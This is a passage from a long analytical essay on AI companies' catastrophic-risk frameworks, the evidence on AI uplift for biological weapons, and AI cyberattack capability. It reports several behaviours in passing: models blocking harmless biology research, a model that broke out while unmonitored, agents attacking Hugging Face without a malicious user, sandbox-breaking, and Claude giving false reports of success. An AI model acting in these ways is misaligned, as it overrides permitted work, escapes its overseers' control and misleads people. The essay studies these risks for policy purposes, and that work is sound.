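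Of these two reasons for moving nuclear weapons off the list, only the physical barriers suggest that the risk from a model is lower. The secrecy suggests that a private company is the wrong place to measure that risk, and a government laboratory could measure it instead.

Psychological harm to chatbot users raises a different problem. Long conversations could plausibly deepen a person's delusions or encourage self-harm. The total harm could also be large. If 500 million people used a chatbot and it contributed to one extra death a year for every 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 deaths a year.

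The other criteria are harder to meet. Evaluators can pose as people in distress and see how the model responds, but the harm depends heavily on what else is happening in the user's life. It is also arguable whether the harm is net new. Harmful online communities existed before 2021, although they didn't give each member a companion available at any hour.

A single suicide is irreversible, which would meet the fifth criterion, but one death is far below the bar for severity. Five thousand deaths over a year would clear that bar, but the company could change the model after learning of the first cases. One can therefore describe the harm as severe or as irremediable, but hardly as both. This makes it a natural subject for product safety, provided the company looks for cases and acts on them. OpenAI studies its models' effects on emotional well-being outside the Preparedness Framework.

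Mass job loss could also be severe by OpenAI's definition. If five million people earning $60,000 a year were out of work for a year, they would lose $300 billion in pay. Some of that money would go to employers and customers instead, so economists might not count all of it as damage. AI capabilities could plausibly cause this harm, and the speed and breadth of the losses could be new, even though machines have replaced workers before.

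Job loss more clearly fails the remaining two criteria. A test can show whether a model can do an accountant's tasks, but not how many accountants employers will dismiss. Governments would also have some time to respond with retraining or income support.

In practice, a risk seems more likely to qualify as a category if the company's own safeguards could reduce it, although this isn't one of the five criteria. A developer can try to block a terrorist's request for help, but a model that replaces an accountant is doing legitimate work that the customer paid for, so a refusal would remove the benefit along with the harm. OpenAI used a similar argument when it removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, writing that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level".

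### Harms that build up slowly

The objection to the fifth criterion is that a catastrophe may not happen at a single moment. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a very powerful AI system seizes control. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, insecurity and economic instability reinforce one another and weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

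*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a related process that requires neither a collapse nor an AI system that tries to take power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems reduce that need, leaders have less reason to respond to what citizens want. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on keeping its workers content. Companies and governments that keep people in charge may be outcompeted by those that don't, so each step toward handing control to AI can be sensible for whoever takes it.

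On this argument, job loss may be reversible while the unemployed can still vote, strike or tax those who gained. If they lose that influence along with their jobs, they may no longer have the means to repair the harm.

A defender of the criteria can answer that slow harms leave more time to notice and respond. Checks before release are also poorly suited to them. No single model would disempower humanity, so evaluators would find that each release added almost nothing to the risk, and a company that held its model back would probably lose customers to a rival. Taxes, competition law and voting rules would matter more.

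The answer about tools is convincing, but the one about time is weaker, because people can notice a process without being able to stop it. The fifth criterion, read strictly, doesn't exclude such a process either. OpenAI wrote "instantaneous *or* irremediable", and a gradual loss of influence that nobody could reverse would be irremediable. Such a loss would be more likely to fail the criteria for measurability or severity. OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a society could lose control over its future while nobody died and the economy grew.

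### Where to set the bar for severity

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 used a much lower threshold. Its definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The figures follow California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

If the lowest amounts the 2025 wording could cover are 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, the threshold for deaths fell by a factor of 40 and the threshold for financial damage by a factor of 200. A poison-gas attack that killed 200 people or a cyberattack that cost $20 billion would count under the 2026 definition but not the 2025 one.

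The lower bar matters particularly for chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person as a pathogen can. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A bar of 50 deaths gives a company much more reason to study chemical attacks in their own right.

Lowering the bar also has a drawback, because the same specialists would have to cover more threat models. The argument for giving these additional risks special treatment in advance is weaker, since society can usually recover from an incident that kills 60 people and learn from it. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it had set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, while other safety work dealt with smaller harms.

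The change has affected OpenAI's tests less than one would expect from the figures. The governance framework sorts capabilities into three tiers, and OpenAI describes the upper two for biology and cybersecurity in almost the same words as the High and Critical levels in its Preparedness Framework. A model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon therefore reaches the middle tier in the governance framework and High in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI changed how much harm counts as severe, but did not require stronger safeguards at a lower level of capability.

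The numerical test also requires a "single incident". Five thousand deaths among chatbot users, spread over a year and many countries, would not meet it, even though the threshold is only 50. Lowering the threshold would not make the test cover slow harm if each death counts as a separate incident.

### Which categories companies and regulators chose

OpenAI's lists have changed twice since 2023, and other institutions have drawn the boundaries differently. The comparison below includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten in February 2026), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version), and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025). Companies can use the code to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act.

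| Document | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattack | AI acting or improving on its own | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Included | Model autonomy | Included |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy, replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards under research | Left out |
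| OpenAI, 2026 governance framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Included | Loss of control, including self-improvement | Included, with an exploratory approach |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Chemical and biological | No separate threshold | Sabotage by AI systems; automated research and development | Left out |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Included | Automated AI research; misalignment, with an exploratory approach | Included |
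| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Included | Loss of control | Included |

All six documents cover biological and chemical weapons, as well as some form of AI acting or improving on its own. This agreement is weaker evidence than six independent assessments would be, because the institutions borrow from one another. OpenAI borrowed from Meta, and it says its 2026 governance framework also draws on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

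Nuclear weapons and manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's 2026 document, which has the same four broad categories as the EU code, but their inclusion did not mean that the company had learned to measure them. On nuclear weapons, OpenAI repeated its reasons from 2025 almost word for word. It described its assessment of manipulation as still at an early stage, and its tiers for loss of control as exploratory except for self-improvement. A regulator can require a company to consider a risk before anyone has a good test for it, which partly answers the complaint that requiring risks to be measurable narrows the list.

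### The search for unknown unknowns

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI planned to "go deep" in the tracked categories, and it looked for new ones through a separate "unknown unknowns" workstream. The most visible part of this search was a public contest in 2023, the Preparedness Challenge.

One of the winning ideas, setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, seems to meet some of the later criteria but may fail others. The damage could easily reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and people would feel it at once. But rumours and fraud could cause panics long before 2021, so the attack might not be net new, and evaluators would struggle to build a test that predicted how depositors and traders would react.

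The other idea was to disrupt flight paths by radio. A single crash might kill a few hundred people, which is too few to count as severe harm under the 2025 definition but enough under the 2026 one. Whether this risk qualifies could depend on which document the staff use.

Neither idea has become a category of its own. The contest did show that a company can collect specific threat models from outsiders for $250,000 in credits, a small amount for OpenAI. But OpenAI asked for forms of misuse, so entries were unlikely to describe a model causing harm without a malicious user.

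OpenAI dropped the separate workstream in 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the removal in a footnote, saying the idea "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The contest shows that the company did not ignore the idea altogether in 2023. The 2025 process still allows for new categories. OpenAI draws on its own research and on outside experts, industry bodies and the US government, and reviews the Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant. But a periodic review can easily become a check of the existing list, while a workstream makes particular people responsible for looking for new risks.

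### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It said it was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds it had imagined in a document mostly dating from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

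OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by late November 2026, so it is unclear whether it will keep the five criteria. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still using the 2025 threshold when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026.

The changes in practice that OpenAI announced in August hint at its direction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes a monitoring system that checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes, which adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI wants the system to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness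 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI is building in alignment and security safeguards earlier and using more computing power to understand how its systems reason.

The monitoring rule depends on a model's overall capability, not on its score in biology or cybersecurity. The rule was introduced because OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that covers every sufficiently capable model still works when staff have misjudged a particular danger.

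In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. The proposed capability measures include perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. The first threshold would prioritize whether people can still monitor the model.

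A general threshold of this kind could catch dangers that nobody had identified, which the five criteria cannot do. But a perplexity score would not show whether a model had become better at writing poetry or at troubleshooting a virus culture. Staff would still need tests for particular dangers to decide whether to screen biology requests, restrict hacking tools or keep the model off the internet.

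## How much could AI help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

How much AI could help someone make a weapon depends on who that person is and what they want to make. AI companies work with two threat models, one in which a novice gets help making a known biological or chemical agent and another in which an expert gets help making a new one.

### Two threat models, two pairs of thresholds

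OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds correspond roughly to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for "chemical and biological".

| Threat model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known agent | High: the model gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon |
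| An expert makes a new agent | Critical: the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a regulated or new biological agent by running laboratory equipment without human help | CB-2: the model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |

The concern about novices is mainly that AI could enable more people to carry out an attack. OpenAI expects a model at High to make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. AI that helps experts could also make an attack more severe. OpenAI warns that a new agent as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones could kill millions of people, with few defences available.

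A model that made existing experts much faster, without replacing any of them, might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold but not Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models ties CB-2 to replacing rare expert talent, which the company considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic had reworded the threshold in August 2026, and thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version covers only models that can substitute for scarce experts.

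Nearly all the published evidence is about biology. OpenAI uses its biology tests to judge whether a model has crossed the thresholds for the whole category, including chemical weapons.

### The first trials, on paper

In early 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. They answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat, some with the internet alone and others with GPT-4 as well. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it on a ten-point accuracy scale, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

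The same year, RAND, an American research institute, asked small teams to role-play attackers planning a biological attack. Expert judges found no significant difference in viability between the plans of teams with AI models and those of teams with only the internet.

Anthropic's own test results changed as its models improved. In 2024 it tested people on basic biology procedures and found no evidence that Claude helped, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Later it gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. People who used Claude Opus 4 without its normal protections scored higher than people with only the internet, and made fewer errors that expert graders considered important. Someone with a good plan would still be far from having a weapon, and company trials of this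 kind had often included only eight to ten people.

### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, compares models with expert virologists on difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94% of the experts, even in the experts' own specialities. Guessing can't explain this score, because each question lists four to ten statements and the answer must pick out every true one. A random guess would be right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

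The test matters because a novice whose experiment fails would once have needed a specialist to explain why. But experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the models to novices. They recruited 57 people for eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the task sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

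The multiplier sounds more impressive than the scores behind it. thinkingaides notes in *Novice Uplift?* that the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so they still got most answers wrong. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. This suggests that the novices could have gotten more out of the models, and that practice or simpler interfaces might increase the uplift even if the models stayed the same.

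Written tests are also becoming less useful for comparing models. A RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many test tasks no longer provide much information. Models' recent gains came mainly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do the physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people five tasks and access to an equipped laboratory. Together, the tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods.

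An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

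The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The detailed results were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest case was growing living cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. For 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked, more people got past the step with AI than without it.

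After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than two and a half times as likely.

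The participants may also have been less prepared than the novices described in the companies' thresholds, who have a basic technical background. About a fifth of the participants came from the humanities or other non-scientific fields. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed AI's effect on the cell-growing task, but hardly any of their participants had much experience.

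### How many people a trial needs

A trial with 153 participants is large for this field but small for measuring a rare success. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without AI and that AI really doubles this to 10%. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. This gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group and 860 in all. With only 76 in each group, the chance of detecting a real doubling falls to roughly one in five.

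Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, which makes an effect easier to detect. Even so, they estimated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for a much easier workflow, in which 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. The number of participants needed depends heavily on the starting rate. Detecting a rise from 25% to 50%, for example, would take only about 55 people in each group.

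Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes the same point less formally, noting that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished the core tasks, that group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

The trial is still good evidence against the most alarming claims about mid-2025 models. If those models had let most novices complete the work, even a small trial would have shown it. But the trial was too small to show whether they doubled a low chance of success, and a doubling would matter a great deal if many people were trying.

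AI might also change how many people try to make a weapon. If, for illustration, AI doubled the number of serious attempts and multiplied each person's chance of success by 1.4, the number of successes would rise by a factor of 2.8. A trial measures only the change in each person's chance of success, because the organisers recruit the participants and give everyone the same goal.

Larger trials are difficult to run. METR (2026) reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that the main barrier to doing more is a shortage of skilled staff, especially for operations, rather than money.

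### Hands-on skill and materials

Many sceptics explain the laboratory result by pointing out that making a weapon requires materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that is hard to write down. A chatbot can describe a technique, but a novice still has to carry it out. Participants in the trial gave this view some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people in the AI group became less convinced over time that the models were helping. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that models like Claude have so far had a relatively limited effect on biosecurity risk, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr.

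In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that this objection treats skills of very different difficulty as one. They write for SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

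Results from the trial's control group partly support them. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected beginners to find hard, and five completed all the core tasks. So inexperience in the laboratory protects society less than one might hope. But those who succeeded did so without AI, which makes it harder to argue that AI is what removes the barrier.

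A stronger reply comes from what went wrong in the AI group. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of one task, in which participants chose pieces of DNA on a computer and then joined them in the laboratory. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the main problem seemed to be poor laboratory technique.

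The laboratory notebooks suggested otherwise. Many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 of the 56 people were using a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. Transcripts showed that the models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

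This weakens the claim that hands-on skill explains the disappointing result, although the 41% figure is probably too high for the novices. The people who found a workable plan may have been more careful or able than the others, so correcting the others' plans might not raise their success rate as much. The reanalysis also doesn't show how much 2026 models would help compared with the internet alone. It comes partly from SecureBio, whose staff also helped write Zhang and colleagues' study, so the evidence on this side is less independent than the number of publications suggests.

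Materials are a more lasting obstacle than skill, because better troubleshooting advice doesn't give anyone access to controlled materials. Hong and colleagues' trial could not test whether a novice could obtain materials, because they supplied the laboratory and everything in it. Governments and suppliers can also make materials harder to obtain without changing the AI models. In June 2026, scientists and AI executives signed an open letter calling for stricter controls on the manufacture of synthetic DNA.

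### Trials with newer models

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. The newest human trial tested Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one outlier strongly affected the results.

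Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't support this conclusion because it had no group working without AI. Both models could have helped a great deal and still produced similar scores. At most, the trial is evidence that Beam didn't add much to what Kimi K3 already offered, and with 20 people that evidence is weak. Reflection has begun early work on laboratory trials for more capable models.

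### Safeguards without proof

Companies had to make decisions before this evidence existed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes automatic filters to stop the model from helping with certain weapons-related tasks. Anthropic called this a precaution. Its models had improved so much on tests that it "could no longer confidently rule out" meaningful help to people with a basic technical education.

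OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. The company treated the system as High in biology and applied the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

A model that does badly on questions about laboratory work probably can't guide anyone through that work, but a novice using a model that does well may still fail in the lab. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. As models improve, a company can therefore lose its evidence that they are safe without gaining evidence that they are dangerous.

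A company could run a laboratory trial to measure how much its model helps, but the result would arrive late. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 nine months before Hong and colleagues published a trial in which the AI group had access to that model. They found no significant uplift, but this doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because the trial could easily have missed a twofold uplift. By the time the trial was published, Anthropic had to make decisions about newer models.

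Safeguards against misuse can also block legitimate research. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. It continued to bar research with both peaceful and military uses, such as virology and toxicology. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the newer Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, though about 40% less often than Fable 5.1. Anthropic passes the blocked requests to a different model, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos, a version with looser restrictions.

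Safeguards also protect people only where a company applies them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's filters did not cover exchanges with contractors who helped improve its models. The case for releasing a model at CB-1 depends on the filters working, so it does not hold for those exchanges. The gap doesn't mean that any contractor sought a weapon.

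### Experts and new weapons

The trials with novices provide little evidence about whether AI could help experts develop something new. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories, whose scientists may already have the skills, materials and equipment that novices lack. The requests show that trained people may want AI's help, but not how much difference it would have made.

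That month Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2, the latest determination available. Anthropic had asked experts to work for up to 16 hours on research scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that 13 of the 16 participants in that scenario said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

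Saving nearly three weeks of work is substantial help, but the results were not very practical, and no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered. These results support the finding that Mythos 5.2 can't replace a rare expert. They give less support to the claim that it doesn't help such an expert much, given the time it saved.

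These decisions also rest on limited evidence from human experts. MCNAIR, which reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, warned that the most important evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Unless Anthropic sets a deciding result in advance, such as a feasibility score, outsiders can see each model improve on the last but not know how close it is to the threshold.

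## How far has AI changed the risk of cyberattack?

An attack on a computer network needs no laboratory or controlled materials, so evaluators can let a model attempt the whole attack in a simulation. The evidence is therefore more direct than for biological weapons. By December 2026, OpenAI's newest models could break into a well-protected simulated network without human help, although that network had no security staff to notice them.

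### How AI could make attacks worse

The simplest worry is that AI will let more people carry out cyberattacks. Breaking into a company has usually taken years of practice, but a person with a grudge and no training could now hand much of the work to a model.

Skilled criminals could also attack more targets. A gang with five good hackers can work on only a few companies at a time, so it picks those that can pay a large ransom. If a model does the skilled work cheaply, the gang can go after hundreds of targets, including clinics and schools that were too small to be worth attacking before.

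A different danger is that AI could enable attacks that hardly anyone could carry out before. The makers of major browsers and operating systems work hard to fix the flaws they know about, so an attacker often needs a "zero-day", a flaw they don't yet know about. Few people can find zero-days in well-protected software and turn them into exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to break in. A model that could do this would give a small group an ability that has mostly belonged to governments and specialist firms.

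OpenAI's two thresholds roughly follow this division. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can mount, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools but no human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

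OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes the disasters that the company wants its safeguards to prevent: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. The financial attack might be too small to count as severe harm under the 2025 framework, but it would count under the 2026 governance framework. OpenAI also prepares for the possibility that a model attacks without a malicious user, as its agents did at Hugging Face.

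### Tests on simulated networks

AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to full control of a small company's network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

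The following month AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office systems on the way to the industrial equipment.

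Both ranges were easier than most real targets. AISI gave the models a foothold inside the network at the start. The networks had no defensive software and no staff monitoring them, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it couldn't be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

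AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It took five months to build, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped review the security design. The network has separate sections for office, management and research systems, and software that automatically looks for attacks on individual machines. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

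The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000. If real networks were so much harder that only 1% of attempts worked, an attacker would still get into ten of them for $16,800 each, which a ransom gang could easily afford. This estimate leaves out the effort of getting a first foothold and finding a model that won't refuse.

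AISI had to make Zero Energy simpler than a real company in several ways. It had no employees going about their work and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the network's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Most importantly, no person or AI system responded to suspicious activity.

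AISI nevertheless calls the results a minimum, because a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved them. The test may therefore understate the models' skill, even if it overstates how often they would get into a guarded network.

Another set of tests gives some reason to think the absence of defenders matters. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model an average success rate of 59% on long, multi-stage attacks, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved evading defences, however, the two models did almost equally well, at 51% and 52%.

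### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also tracks progress with a large set of shorter tasks, each testing a particular skill. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means growing by a factor of about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate had dropped to 4.7 months, which means a factor of about 5.9.

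Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then did much better than even the faster trend. Getting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. At that rate, models would have reached eight-hour tasks in about August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI estimated at eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 had done so on five of them.

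Six tasks are too few to support a precise estimate, and AISI had timed people on only some of them. For most of its tasks, it relies on experts' guesses of how long the work would take. The test is also close to the limit of what it can measure, since it can't distinguish a model slightly better than the hardest task requires from one that is vastly better. AISI says it's unclear whether the two models' results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

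An outside study also found fast growth. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019 overall (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Lyptus and AISI used different tasks, so their agreement makes it less likely that the fast growth comes from a quirk of AISI's tests. Neither estimate measures how often an attack would succeed against a real organisation.

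### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to run an espionage campaign. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions. Claude's output sometimes included false reports of success, so the attackers had to check it.

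This is Anthropic's own account of how people misused its product. It supports the worry about scale more than the worry about novices, because a state-sponsored group could probably have attacked some of these targets anyway. AI seems to have let the group attack many organisations with few people.

More cases followed in 2026. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports separate recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack left some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions down for days.

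Such cases show that attackers use AI, but not what they would have achieved without it. AISI's tests on simulated networks don't show this either, because the models worked alone and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. There is strong evidence of what models can do in cyberattacks, but none of the evidence here compares attackers with and without AI, as the laboratory trial did for novice biologists. This gap matters less than it would in biology, because a user's lack of skill does little to protect the target when a model can complete the whole attack itself.

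### Was GPT-6 Astra really Critical?

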